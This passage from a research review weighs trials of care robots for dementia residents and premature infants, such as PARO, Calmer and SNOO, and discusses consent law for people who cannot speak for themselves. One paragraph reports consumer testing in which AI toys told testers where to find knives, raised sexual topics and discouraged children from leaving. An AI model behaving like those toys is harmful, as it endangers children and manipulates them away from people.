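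Fan and colleagues also found less anxiety, but no significant change in depression, quality of life, cognition or overall psychiatric symptoms. They count 15 studies, but these are 15 papers about nine trials. They included only trials with a standard-care control group, so their results cannot show whether a robot works better than a soft toy.

Kim and Jeon reviewed 34 reports of randomised trials, some of them with children, and pooled results from 20 of them. Only one of the seven outcomes improved significantly. Neuropsychiatric symptoms, which include agitation, anxiety and delusions, improved by 0.44 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.84). Six trials contributed to this result, and leaving out any one of five of them made it non-significant. Kim and Jeon also calculated that the true effect in a new setting would probably fall between −0.42 and 1.30, so residents' symptoms could get worse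 in a home that bought robots.

The exception among the six was a Spanish trial, which used raters who did not know which patients had the robot. According to Kim and Jeon, it found no effect on total symptom scores in the nursing home. Leaving it out raised the pooled benefit to 0.54. This is a reason to suspect that unblinded raters contributed to the benefit found elsewhere, though one trial cannot show that they produced it. Kim and Jeon rated none of the 34 reports as having a low overall risk of bias, mainly because trials cannot hide a robot from the people using it.

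Another of the six was a US trial of PARO with 61 people, and its published results are contradictory. Its table seems to show anxiety and depression scores rising in the PARO group, and its abstract describes them as increased, but its conclusion describes a decrease in anxiety. Kim and Jeon assumed that the numbers meant improvement. Without this trial, their main result was no longer significant. Fan and colleagues' finding on anxiety depends on the same trial and one other, which together had 102 people. Kim and Jeon's paper also has errors, such as attributing the Queensland staff's ratings of agitation to a study from Hong Kong.

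The largest effect in Fan and colleagues' pool, 1.05 standard deviations, came from a four-month British trial of the cheaper robotic cats and dogs. They list 63 residents in the trial's analysis. Someone other than the resident answered the symptom questionnaire, so the score has the same weakness as the staff ratings in Queensland.

Some reviews report that residents with robots took less medication. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a 2023 review, counts two studies in which PARO seemed to reduce the need for drugs for psychiatric symptoms. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* cites a pooled change in medication of half a standard deviation, presumably a reduction, although the minus signs are missing from the printed figures. Drug charts are more objective than opinions about someone's mood, but the nurses who decide whether to ask for a sedative usually know who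 has the robot. Taking part in a study may also have made them more reluctant to use drugs.

### Severe dementia

The best results for severe dementia come from a Norwegian trial in which nurses led half-hour group sessions with PARO, a robotic seal, twice a week for 12 weeks. The analysis covered 53 residents. According to Kim and Jeon, quality of life did not improve significantly overall (p = 0.12), but it did among residents with severe dementia (p = 0.008). *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* adds that in this subgroup, quality of life stayed stable and the use of psychotropic drugs was lower. The finding deserves a follow-up because these residents are similar to the people this report is about. However, it comes from a subgroup of a small trial, and the control group received no extra time with a nurse, so the nurses may have helped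 more than the robot.

The Queensland results also apply to many people with severe dementia, since the three groups' average scores on a cognitive test were between 6.5 and 8.3 out of 30. In *Does Cognitive Impairment and Agitation in Dementia Influence Intervention Effectiveness?* (2018), Jones, Moyle and colleagues looked more closely at the 138 residents who had PARO. Those with milder impairment showed more pleasure at week 10, although the link was weak. Residents who were very agitated at the start were still very agitated at the end, and Jones and colleagues recommend restricting PARO to people with low to moderate agitation.

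That advice may be right, but the analysis does not establish it. People who are agitated one month tend to be agitated the next, whether or not they have a robotic seal. To find out whether PARO helped the agitated residents who received it, the researchers would have to compare them with equally agitated residents in the other two groups. *Artificial intelligence-enabled social robots for facilitating social interactions in patients with dementia*, a review from July 2026, takes the opposite view of impairment. It considers animal robots particularly suitable for people with moderate to severe dementia because the robots make few social demands.

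### Residents who disliked the robot

An average can hide a few people whom the robot upsets. In Queensland, the PARO group showed more anger than the usual-care group in weeks 1 and 5. Moyle and colleagues reviewed the videos and found that a small number of residents were responsible, none of whom was angry at the seal itself. They were angry because PARO had interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling it, or an assistant had taken it away. The researchers accept that anger may be an adverse effect of the sessions.

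Families had consented on behalf of residents who could not, and the assistants asked for each resident's spoken assent before every session. This protects residents who can say no, but those who cannot speak depend on the assistant recognising some other form of refusal. Thirteen of the 157 people recruited for the PARO group never started because they refused or were unavailable, and the paper does not give separate counts.

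Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, checked more actively for dislike. Staff at six Japanese group homes first reported whether each resident had an aversion to animals or plush toys, then watched how the resident reacted when introduced to PARO. The trial excluded anyone who showed aversion from later sessions. This was kind to the residents, but it means the trial's report of no harm applies only to people who had already tolerated PARO.

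Offering residents a choice of robots reveals more than asking whether they accept one. In Koh and colleagues' study of a Queensland home, staff brought two kinds of robotic pet to each session. Residents chose cats and dogs, and nobody chose the bird. A 90-year-old woman said that reaching out to pat the animal hurt her shoulder. If she had been unable to speak, she might have stopped reaching, and staff could easily have concluded that she had lost interest.

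### Robots that lift, feed, monitor or talk

Robots that lift or feed residents can injure them, whereas a robot seal that doesn't help a resident can simply be left unused. There is also much less evidence about lifting and feeding robots than about robot seals. The trials of the Barcelona and Obi feeding robots excluded people with advanced dementia, so they can't be used to estimate how often either robot would misread a resident who turns her head away.

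Studies of conversational robots also tend to involve people who can answer. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a review from July 2026, includes a three-week pilot in which the humanoid robot Pepper led memory and movement exercises for eight people with mild impairment or mild dementia. They mostly showed positive emotions, but the pilot had no control group. In another pilot, 19 people with Alzheimer's disease generally liked talking to a robot called Ludwig, although the conversations were shorter than those with a human and had more misunderstandings. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. Standard psychological scales showed no consistent improvement, yet four of the five wanted to keep the robot. This is good evidence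 that they liked it, but people who cannot express a preference cannot provide such evidence.

Robots can also let relatives visit by video. *Living with a robot at home* describes 20 telepresence robots, which are video screens on wheels, in five Canadian care homes between 2021 and 2024. Families could start a call and drive the robot without help from staff or any action by the resident. This helps residents who cannot operate a phone, but it also means that they cannot decline the call. All 18 residents in the study had to be able to communicate in English or Chinese.

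The main trials of PainChek, a pain-monitoring app, tested only whether its assessments agreed with those of other observers. Care home managers also need to know whether residents have less pain once staff start using it, which requires comparing homes with and without the app.

The newest projects have not yet filled these gaps. The UC Davis study of humanoid robots and the University of New Hampshire's work in people's homes, both from 2026, are still under way, so their announcements are evidence of interest in the robots but don't show that they help. Press reports also call for caution. HealthDay's *Robotic pets help dementia patients recover and return home* (2026) describes a year-long trial at a Florida hospital and credits robotic pets with reducing fall risks and physical complications. The patients had mild to moderate dementia, so even a full publication with the same results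 would not show how the pets affect people with severe dementia.

### Whether robots saved staff time

The anthropologist James Wright watched staff at a Japanese care home try three robots: PARO, Pepper and Hug, which lifts people. Care workers gave up on Hug within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long, and it could lift only a few residents comfortably. Pepper led exercise sessions, but a care worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that residents would join in. PARO was more popular at first, but staff had to supervise its use after one resident kept trying to strip off its fur and another would not eat or go to bed without it. Staff also had to move, clean, charge and store the robots, and Wright concluded that they had not saved labour.

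This was one home, and the robots have improved since. But Koh and colleagues found something similar in 2026 with much simpler machines. Their protocol let staff leave residents alone with a robotic pet, yet staff stayed for every session. Giving seven residents three individual half-hour sessions each week would take up to 10.5 hours of staff time. The staff thought the time was well spent because the pets gave them a reason to sit down with people who usually kept to their rooms. One recreation worker described a resident who hardly ever stopped walking but settled on the couch with a robotic pet and sometimes fell asleep. The same home used to have a robot seal, but it ended up in a cupboard.

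Inoue and colleagues tested PARO with as little staff involvement as possible. Staff put it on a table in the common room for an hour, either once or three times a week, and helped only when someone could not reach it or would not share it. After a month, the burden on carers had fallen by 3.3 points more on a 60-point scale in the three-times-a-week group than in the once-a-week group. Residents' symptoms had also fallen by 2.0 points more on a 36-point scale, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

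A lighter burden benefits staff and may help residents indirectly, but it does not measure the residents' welfare. The chief care worker at each home filled in both scales and almost certainly knew how often PARO was used. The pandemic stopped the trial early, and the analysis included 85 residents, although the plan was to recruit 147. The trial also had no group without PARO. Takanori Shibata, who invented the robot, is a co-author of the paper.

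### The missing trial

These studies support offering a soft animal for short periods to a resident who cannot speak for herself, with someone nearby who will take it away if she seems unhappy. A cheap toy is a reasonable first choice, whatever one thinks about letting her believe it is alive. Moyle and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and add that PARO should not replace time with staff. The studies do not support leaving such a resident alone with a machine that feeds, lifts or washes her.

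A better trial would enrol people who cannot report how they feel and follow them for at least a year. It would compare a working robot, the same robot switched off, usual care, and an equal amount of time with a person. Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023) made the last of these comparisons in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, giving 45 hospital patients two one-hour sessions with PARO and 42 others the same time with a research assistant. Participants who disliked the robot should be free to stop using it, but the researchers should keep them in the analysis.

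The raters should see silent video of the resident's face, with the seal out of the frame and clips from all the groups mixed together. They would still be judging her by her expression, but would not know what she was holding. The researchers should also record how many hours a day people spend with her.

Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a given difference between two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

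n = (15.7 / d²) × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here d is the difference measured in standard deviations, m is the number of residents in each home, and ρ measures how much residents of the same home resemble one another. In Queensland, ρ was 0.068 for staff ratings of agitation, and homes in the trial had about 15 residents each. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 770 residents per group, more than five times as many as Moyle and colleagues had.

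A care home can run a much smaller test to find out whether one resident prefers the seal switched on. Staff would give her eight pairs of sessions, with the seal on in one session and off in the other, and toss a coin to decide the order in each pair. A relative who sees only her face then picks the session in each pair that she seemed to enjoy more. By guessing, the relative would pick the switched-on seal in at least seven of the eight pairs only about 3.5% of the time. If the relative cannot tell the sessions apart, the home has little reason to buy her the robot instead of the toy.

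## What robots and automated devices have done for infants and children

Infants can tell researchers even less than residents with dementia can, because an infant has never been able to say what she likes. Trials of machines that hold, rock or monitor babies therefore depend on observers, sensors and parents. Trials of robots for older children have an advantage because most of those children could talk.

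### Calmer and human hands

Premature babies in intensive care go through painful procedures 10 to 12 times a day on average, as Ranger, Albert and colleagues (2021) report in *Cerebral hemodynamic response to a therapeutic bed for procedural pain management*. Holding a baby against a parent's bare skin is one of the best ways to relieve this pain, but parents cannot always be there. Calmer, a robotic platform from the University of British Columbia, replaces the mattress in the incubator. After a nurse records the mother's heart and breathing rates, Calmer plays a heartbeat at her rate, and its skin-like surface rises and falls by a centimetre in time with her breathing.

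*Calmer* (Holsti, MacLean and colleagues, 2019) compared the platform with human touch in 49 premature babies who needed a blood test from the heel. Twenty-two lay on Calmer, which started 15 minutes before anyone touched them for the test. The other 27 had *facilitated tucking*, in which a caregiver's hands gently hold the baby's head and limbs in a curled position. Every baby also had a soother.

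A coder who did not know the purpose of the study scored the babies' pain from video, on a scale up to nine. During the heel prick, the average score was 4.0 for babies on Calmer and 3.2 for those who were tucked. The average heart rate was 180 beats a minute in both groups.

The researchers had expected Calmer to do better than human hands, but they found no significant difference. The trial does not show that the robot gave babies the same level of pain relief as a human, although Holsti said in a statement from UBC Faculty of Medicine that it had. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.45 points in Calmer's favour to 2.72 points in favour of human hands, and Holsti and colleagues treat two points as the smallest difference that matters clinically. They accept that they may not be able to rule out a difference that large. Even if the two methods are equally good, a trial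 would need roughly 115 babies in each group for an 80% chance of showing that Calmer is at most one point worse.

It is also unclear how much either method helped, because every baby in the trial had some treatment. Holsti and colleagues point to an earlier group of similar, untreated babies, who averaged six points. Ranger and colleagues describe Calmer as working 50% better than no treatment, but a fall from six to four is a one-third reduction, and the soother may have caused part of it. Tucking is also a weak comparison, because Lord and colleagues rate the evidence for it in premature babies as very uncertain.

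Ranger and colleagues measured oxygen in the front of the brain in 28 of the babies and again found no significant difference between Calmer and tucking. Levels dipped below 60% during the heel prick in three of the 12 babies on Calmer and four of the 16 who had tucking, and never fell below 50%. These results are mildly reassuring about safety, but brain oxygen doesn't measure how much the heel prick hurt.

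Holsti and colleagues say that parents should always be the first choice, and they refuse on principle to test Calmer against a baby's own family. They also estimate that Calmer could save their 60-bed unit about $380,000 a year in nursing time, because nurses would no longer have to hold babies during blood tests. A short-staffed hospital would therefore have a reason to use Calmer even when someone could hold the baby.

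### A mattress that helped the parents

A similar product, the BABYBE mattress, moves with the mother's breathing and transmits her heartbeat. *Simulated kangaroo care in very preterm infants does not reduce physiological instability* (Hartley, Adjei and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 23 babies in a London hospital, switching it on and off in alternate 12-hour periods for five days. The researchers counted pauses in breathing of more than 15 seconds, which are common in very premature babies and can deprive them of oxygen. The babies had 1.5 more pauses per period with the mattress on, a difference that chance could explain (confidence interval −0.2 to 3.2). Their oxygen levels and heart rates were no steadier with it on.

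The trial needed 56 babies but ended early because the manufacturer stopped making the mattress. The babies also stayed on the warm gel surface when the mattress was switched off, so the trial tested only the added movement and heartbeat. But an earlier study of 20 babies had a similar result. Skin-to-skin holding changed their heart rate variability, and the mattress did not. Hartley and colleagues suggest that holding may work because the baby and the adult respond to each other. *Affective Touch in Preterm Infant Development* also mentions the parent's warmth and smell. Neither Calmer nor BABYBE imitates smell or responds to what the baby does.

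Hartley and colleagues report that the mattress improved bonding and reduced parents' anxiety. It did not seem to make parents hold their babies less, since the babies spent 0.6 of every 12 hours out of the cot with the mattress on and 0.7 with it off, but this comparison covered only five days in a unit that encourages holding. A device that does nothing for a baby directly might still help her through her parents, and a trial that measured only her breathing would not detect this benefit.

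### Cots that rock a crying baby

SNOO, made by the US company Happiest Baby, is a cot for use at home from birth to six months. A parent zips the baby into a cotton sack and clips it to the sides of the bed, which holds her on her back. The cot rocks slowly and plays a soothing sound. If a microphone picks up crying above a set loudness, the rocking and sound increase through four levels. When the crying stops, they gradually return to the lowest level. If the crying continues for about three minutes, the cot switches off and alerts the parents. Parents can change how sensitive the cot is or control it by hand.

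According to Crowell & Moring's *The FDA Appears to Expand Its Definition of a “Medical Device”* (2023), a law firm's notice, the FDA authorised SNOO in March 2023. The authorisation covers keeping babies on their backs, which is associated with a lower risk of sudden infant death, but not soothing them or helping them sleep. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for SNOO Smart Sleeper* cites evidence that about 98.7% of 1,012 users stayed on their backs. Data on 106,723 users did not show a higher rate of sudden death, but they were too poor to give a precise rate. The packaging must warn that nobody has shown that SNOO reduces sudden death.

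A sack clipped to a bed restrains the baby, so its safety is important. The FDA limits its use to babies who cannot yet roll over consistently and says the cot does not replace adult supervision. The agency also required another study because the company's data did not adequately cover the babies most at risk. Syfrah, a website that tracks trials, lists a study of 1,000 caregivers of such babies as still recruiting after its expected completion date.

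Happiest Baby advertises SNOO as proven to add at least an hour of sleep a night. The best test of that claim here is *Preventing postpartum insomnia* (Quin, Tikotzky and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial of 127 first-time mothers in Australia with symptoms of insomnia during pregnancy. Each mother received a cot that responds to crying, a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, or a booklet about sleep. By the mothers' reports, babies in the cot fell asleep somewhat faster than those in the booklet group but otherwise slept about the same.

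The cot did not clearly reduce the mothers' insomnia either. Over the year after birth, mothers with the cot scored 0.87 points lower than the booklet group on a 28-point insomnia scale, while mothers who had therapy scored 2.01 points lower. Only the effect of therapy was statistically significant. At six months, mothers with the cot reported sleeping longer. They were also the most satisfied, rating their treatment 88 out of 100, compared with 77 for therapy and 56 for the booklet. A developer who judged the cot by parents' ratings would therefore conclude that it had worked best, although therapy reduced insomnia more and the babies slept about the same.

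A cot can also seem to work because a baby is getting older or her parents expect an improvement. In *Effectiveness of the Contours Vibes™ soothing vibrations infant and toddler crib mattress* (Hausenblas and Hooper, 2022), 24 babies slept for a week on their usual mattress, a week on a vibrating mattress that was switched off, and a week on the same mattress switched on. Some sleep and health outcomes improved while the vibration was still off. All the babies had the three weeks in the same order, so the further improvement in the last week might also have come with time.

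### A quiet baby and a contented one

When a baby stops crying, a microphone records the same silence whether the rocking comforted her, she was about to fall asleep anyway, or she is worn out and still hungry.

In *Infant crying and the calming response*, Möller, de Vente and Rodenburg (2019) studied this kind of soothing in 69 babies. They made the babies fuss by suddenly laying them on their backs, then had a parent or a smart crib soothe them for two minutes. The crib worked about as well as the parents, according to a later summary by researchers, some of them employed by SNOO's maker. But the experimenters knew why the babies were fussing, and that it was not from hunger or pain, whereas most of a caregiver's task at home is working out the reason.

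That summary appears in *Longitudinal Infant Sleep Monitoring Using a Sensor-Enabled Responsive Bassinet* (Gluck, Lillis and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of SNOO, which used the cots' activity logs from 26,187 babies. In about half of night-time fussing episodes, the cot returned to its lowest level before anyone picked up the baby or the cot switched off. After the first such episode, the cot ran for another two and a half hours on average in babies' first two weeks, and about four and a half hours by five to six months.

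The logs cannot show how many of these babies needed something. Gluck and colleagues had no records of feeding, and they counted a baby as asleep whenever the cot was at its lowest level or on its way down to it, which can take 20 minutes. They acknowledge that a quiet baby may be awake. They expect that the cot would not make a baby sleep through hunger, which is plausible because she could start crying again, but they did not test it. Suppose that 30 of every 100 fussing babies are hungry and the other 70 only need help getting back to sleep. Two very different cots could produce the same log:

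| | Hungry babies who go quiet | Other babies who go quiet | Episodes the log counts as resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cot that quiets only babies who need no feed | 0 of 30 | 50 of 70 | 50% |
| Cot that also quiets hungry babies | 20 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 50% |

Researchers could tell these cots apart by having parents offer a feed soon after randomly chosen episodes of fussing that the cot had resolved. With the second cot, 20 of every 50 babies would be hungry. Some babies suck for comfort, so parents should also offer feeds at quiet times without prior fussing, for comparison. Weight gain would be a slower check. Until someone runs such tests, a high rate of resolved fussing is not evidence that a cot is good for babies, and a developer who trained a cot to raise that rate might make it better at quieting hungry babies.

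The lack of a control group also makes it hard to tell whether SNOO lengthened babies' sleep. At two to three months, the longest stretch of sleep was about an hour longer for babies in SNOO than for babies in studies that used parents' diaries. But families who stopped using the cot early, perhaps because it did not work, dropped out of the data, and only about half the babies with data on a typical night met the criteria for inclusion. Some babies would also have settled without any rocking. A fair comparison would turn off the cot's response to crying for some families, chosen at random, while keeping the sack and the steady sound.

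### Robots for children who can talk

Huggable is a robotic teddy bear that a hospital worker operates and speaks through remotely. In *Social Robots for Hospitalized Children* (2019), Logan, Breazeal and colleagues randomly assigned 54 children aged three to ten to the robot, an animated version of it on a tablet, or an ordinary toy bear with an adult present. Children who had the robot reported more positive feelings than those with the toy, and they were more joyful and agreeable than either other group. Because the groups had about 18 children each and the sessions were short, the trial is better evidence that children enjoyed the robot than that it helped them get through a hospital stay. The trial also does not show how well an AI system would do, because a person chose what the bear said.

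Other robots distract children from needles. In *Reducing children's pain and distress towards flu vaccinations* (2013), Beran and colleagues randomly assigned 57 children aged four to nine to have an injection with or without a small humanoid robot that talked to them. Children, parents, nurses and researchers all rated pain and distress lower with the robot, by between 0.49 and 0.90 standard deviations, but they all knew whether the robot was there. The other children had only the usual care from a nurse, so a cartoon or an adult talking to them might have worked as well.

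The children's own ratings make these results more convincing than an observer's scores alone would, but the results do not show that the same robots would help a child who cannot speak. Huggable's appeal depended partly on conversation, and a child who does not understand what a robot is doing may find it frightening. Distraction is easier to use with nonverbal children, because a child may watch a moving object without understanding any words. A nurse could try it during a harmless procedure, such as taking a child's temperature, and stop if the child turned away or stiffened. Even if it worked, a child absorbed in a robot might show less pain than she felt, so the robot should not replace pain relief.

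### AI toys and monitors

Toys that converse using a language model have brought this technology to much younger children without comparable trials. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several. One, a teddy bear called Kumma, told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual subjects in long conversations. Some toys acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to leave. The testers were adults looking for failures, so the results do not show how often a child would encounter them. But a three-year-old might not know that anything was wrong with such answers, and a toy that discourages her from leaving competes with the people around her for her attention. Babies who cannot yet talk would not be affected by the bad advice, but the toys might still draw their attention away from people.

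The case for monitors is stronger because they can detect things that people miss. In the BABYBE trial, software analysed recordings of the babies' breathing and found 1,157 pauses, while the nurses' notes for the same babies listed 27. Researchers who checked the software's first list of 2,118 possible pauses rejected 257 (12%). Even so, a trial that relied on the notes would have missed nearly all of the pauses it was meant to measure.

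Finding more pauses does not by itself help a baby. Most of the pauses probably ended on their own, and an alarm for each one would have sent nurses to many babies who needed nothing. Hartley and colleagues note that even short pauses can reduce oxygen and brain activity, but a hospital would need another trial to learn which ones nurses should respond to. At home, the information can also worry parents. One mother in Quin and colleagues' trial thought afterwards that the cot's app may have made her more anxious about her baby's sleep.

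### Development over years

*Study reveals that sucrose may not reduce the impact of neonatal pain*, from BC Children's Hospital Research Institute, describes research on 192 very premature babies from three Canadian hospitals, one of which does not give sugar before painful procedures. Sugar lowers babies' pain scores during a procedure, but in this study it did not reduce the long-term effects of early pain. The researchers did not randomise the babies, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that Calmer protects a baby's development just because the baby grimaces less during a blood test.

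Calmer's developers have started to study its longer-term effects. Their registry entry, *Calmer Brains in Very Preterm Infants*, reports that babies who used it for three weeks had 25% greater head growth than babies who did not. The entry doesn't give a confidence interval or the number of babies for that result. *Creating a Calmer NICU*, the entry for a pilot of similar length, planned for only 30 babies. The next study will scan the brains of about 20 babies when they reach their original due dates. Head size and brain scans may give early signs of a benefit, but they don't show whether a child later learns or walks more easily.

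There is even less evidence about attachment. The SNOO logs stop at six months. Quin and colleagues followed families for a year, but measured sleep, mood and mothers' beliefs about sleep rather than how the babies behaved towards their parents. Their Australian trial was also too small to settle the question. If 60% of babies normally formed a secure attachment and a cot reduced this to 50%, a trial would need about 385 babies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change, nearly nine times as many as had the cot in that trial.

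Such a trial would have to observe the children with their parents at about age one, and test their language and movement later. It should also record how long each baby is held. A cot that settles a baby at night might leave the parents with more energy to hold the baby during the day, or give them fewer reasons to pick the baby up.

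## What can stand in for consent

Babies cannot consent to a hospital testing a cot on them for several years, so someone else would have to give permission. Adults with capacity give permission for themselves, and their consent serves three purposes. It protects them, because they can refuse a machine that seems dangerous or useless. It authorises the carer, who would otherwise have no right to touch them. It also lets them stop, so someone who accepts a robot's help at lunch can send it away halfway through.

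A guardian's signature replaces only part of a ward's consent, though people tend to treat it as doing everything her consent would do. It may authorise the robot, but it protects the ward only as well as the guardian understands the robot, and it doesn't help her when the robot offers her a spoonful of food she doesn't want. She also needs safety rules and outside review to protect her, and someone or something that responds when she refuses.

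### Permission from someone else

Studies of robots in dementia care rely heavily on relatives' consent. In *Use of a Social Robot (LOVOT) for Persons With Dementia*, a study in three Danish nursing homes, a spouse, son or daughter signed for most of the residents. Only one of the 63 patients in the London test of PainChek consented personally. *Positive Emotional Responses to Socially Assistive Robots in People With Dementia* got consent from the families of people with moderate or severe dementia, then explained the procedures to the participants in plain language and asked for their approval too.

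A relative may be the only outsider who considers whether a person should take part, because some robot studies need no ethics approval. The regional ethics committee told the LOVOT team that its project did not need approval because the robot was not a medical device and the project involved no new treatment. Swiss law exempted the study in *Older Adults’ Engagement and Mood During Robot-Assisted Group Activities in Nursing Homes* from ethics review. The nursing homes in that study gave consent and told residents about the voluntary sessions, but a home may have its own reasons for wanting a robot to succeed.

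Relatives also have less legal power than many of them assume. In England and Wales, a daughter cannot consent to her mother's care merely as next of kin. She needs a power of attorney that covers such decisions, or a court must appoint her. Otherwise the carers decide under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies from the age of 16. They must act in the mother's best interests, take account of her past and present wishes, and consult her family where practicable. They must also consider whether something less restrictive would work equally well. If a feeding robot works only when a belt holds her in front of its camera, having an aide feed her with a spoon is less restrictive.

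### Best interests or the best interpretation of her will

The committee that monitors the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to replace the best-interests standard for adults. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), it tells states to support people in making their own decisions. If significant efforts to establish what someone wants are unsuccessful, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". The committee objects that best-interests decisions let other people's values override a disabled adult's, while adults without disabilities may take risks and make mistakes. For disabled children, the convention makes best interests a primary consideration.

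Suppose a resident has always hated gadgets and pulls away from the feeding robot, but eats more with it than when the rushed staff feed her. Under the Mental Capacity Act, her carers could decide that the extra food outweighs her dislike. Under the committee's approach, they would have to find another way to feed her.

Defenders of the best-interests standard reply that some people have left no evidence of their will, and others have left conflicting evidence. If the resident once said she would accept any machine rather than be a burden to her daughter, somebody has to choose between following that remark and responding to the way she pulls away now. The committee's phrase does not settle that choice or the argument between Dworkin and Dresser.

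When nobody knows anything about a person's wishes, the two standards give much the same answer, because an interpreter can assume only that she wants what nearly everyone wants, such as food and relief from pain. The standards differ most when her wishes are clear and following them would harm her. If she refuses care from a robot, the committee's standard should usually be practical to follow, because a human can do the same job. It is much harder to follow if she refuses washing from anyone.

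### Whether contentment can count as consent

A resident who lacks capacity may still be visibly happy with her care. In June 2026 the UK's highest court ruled on whether such contentment can amount to consent, but the ruling covered only confinement. Since a 2014 decision known as Cheshire West, the law had treated people as deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, however happy they were. People who lacked capacity could not consent to this, so an estimated 400,000 or more needed formal legal safeguards.

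Northern Ireland's health minister wanted a new code that would let such people consent by expressing positive feelings about their care. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), the UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed this and overruled *Cheshire West* (2014). It held that someone may be able to give or withhold valid consent to confinement if she has a basic awareness of her living arrangements and can communicate whether she is happy with them. It also replaced the *Cheshire West* test with a broader assessment, which includes the type, duration and effects of the restrictions.

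The draft code requires evidence of a positive attitude, such as a resident regularly saying she likes where she lives or seeming keen to return after a trip. A lack of objection is not enough. The people confining her must always be able to explain why they think she consents, and the minister plans a formal review at least once a year. The draft also says that people with capacity cannot consent in advance to being deprived of their liberty after they lose capacity. People who share Dworkin's view of earlier decisions will find that hard to accept.

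The court said that nobody should infer consent when there is serious doubt about a person's attitude, and that compliance may carry little weight if sedatives are suppressing the person's objections. The same reasoning seems to apply to a companion robot that distracts a resident every time she walks towards the door, because her calmness would then be poor evidence that she wants to stay.

The ruling concerns where people may be kept, so it does not make a smile at a feeding robot valid consent to being fed. It also offers little to people who cannot form a wish to leave. The judges agreed that a 12-year-old with profound disabilities, who responded like a baby of a few months, had not been deprived of her liberty, and they took the same view of people in the final stages of dementia. This account of liberty is coherent, but it removes formal outside review from some of the people least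 able to complain. A judge has since applied the ruling to children under 16, according to *AGNI and children* (2026), a post on the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy that refers to the case by its initials.

Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". The judges pointed to other safeguards, including the best-interests duty, the right to respect for private life and reviews of care plans, which councils should carry out at least yearly. In October 2026 another judge relied on similar safeguards in the case of twin sisters, PK and MK. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) reports that he rejected the argument that someone independent of the state had to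 oversee the restrictions on them. A yearly review would do little to protect someone from a robot that made the same mistake at every meal.

### Which behaviour counts as refusal

UK government guidance on the ruling, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), counts trying to leave, refusing care and pushing staff away as possible objections. It also treats some staff actions as evidence of an objection, such as hiding a resident's medicine because she objects to it. The guidance advises staff to ask how they know what she understands and wants, rather than whether she is compliant.

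*Distributed agency in HRI* (Graf, Zarp-Falden and colleagues, 2024) used a looser rule in a Danish care home for people with dementia, where a plant-watering robot moved around the common rooms. The researchers took a positive or neutral response to the robot as consent and a negative one as withdrawal. The ethics committee had advised this because it thought people with dementia would find an explicit yes-or-no decision stressful. The residents' legal guardians had consented, and staff had told the residents about the study, though nobody could be sure how much they understood.

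A neutral response is a good enough substitute for consent when a robot only waters the plants, because a resident who ignores the robot loses very little. It is much too weak for a robot that touches people, because someone who is asleep, sedated or unable to move gives a neutral response to everything.

Negative responses can be hard to recognise too. In three situations residents grabbed the robot aggressively, and some tried to tip it over. Graf and colleagues report that the robot frightened nobody and treat the grabbing mainly as a reason to build sturdier robots. But under the study's rule, a resident who tries to tip the robot over may be withdrawing.

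In *Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO using video-reflexive ethnography (VRE)*, Ohno, Zeid and colleagues (2026) asked ten residents in Canadian long-term care for spoken assent at the start of each group session with the robotic seal. They checked again as the seal passed from one person to the next. Any word or behaviour that suggested discomfort ended that resident's turn.

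Assent also depends on what a person thinks she is accepting. Tamir argues that deception can deprive people of the knowledge they need to consent to a robot's care. When a resident strokes a robot cat because its fur is soft, her assent doesn't depend on a mistake, since the fur really is soft. But if she lets a humanoid robot wash her because she thinks it is a nurse, she has not assented to being washed by a robot.

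### How long a refusal must last

When courts decide whether someone objects to where she lives, they look for a pattern. The UK Supreme Court thought that a woman known as MEG had consented to her placement despite occasional outbursts, because she was generally happy there. The judge in the twins' case did not treat their challenging behaviour as an objection to their home. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a woman known as TW repeatedly expressed objections to her care home, but mainly to people outside it. An experienced assessor who had been unable to meet her concluded that she was not deprived of her liberty. The council's social worker thought the assessor's view of the case was incomplete.

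A robot needs a faster rule, because withdrawing a spoon is far less disruptive than moving someone to another home. It should stop at the first sign of refusal, and staff can look for patterns over the following days. If it waited until a resident had turned away for ten seconds, she might learn that turning away achieves nothing and stop doing it, like the daughter who stopped tapping on the settee.

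A rule that is quick to stop the feeding produces false stops. If the software mistook an ordinary movement for refusal on 2% of spoonfuls, a meal of 40 spoonfuls would have about a 55% chance of at least one needless stop (1 − 0.98^40). This hardly matters if an aide can restart the robot in a few seconds, but if every stop ended the meal, the resident would often go hungry.

Some existing machines respond to possible refusal by doing more. The Barcelona feeding robot could move closer to patients who did not respond, and the SNOO cot rocks faster while a baby keeps crying. Most of these babies may need faster rocking, but the cot cannot distinguish a baby who wants more from one who wants it to stop.

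### When care may go on

Carers sometimes have to continue despite a refusal. A resident may fight every wash, but leaving her in soiled clothes could damage her skin. The Mental Capacity Act allows restraint only if the carer reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and only in proportion to how likely and how serious that harm is. The Act's rules for research are stricter. Researchers may not do anything to which a participant who lacks capacity appears to object, unless it is meant to protect her from harm or to reduce pain or discomfort. If she indicates in any way that she wants to leave the study, they must withdraw her without delay.

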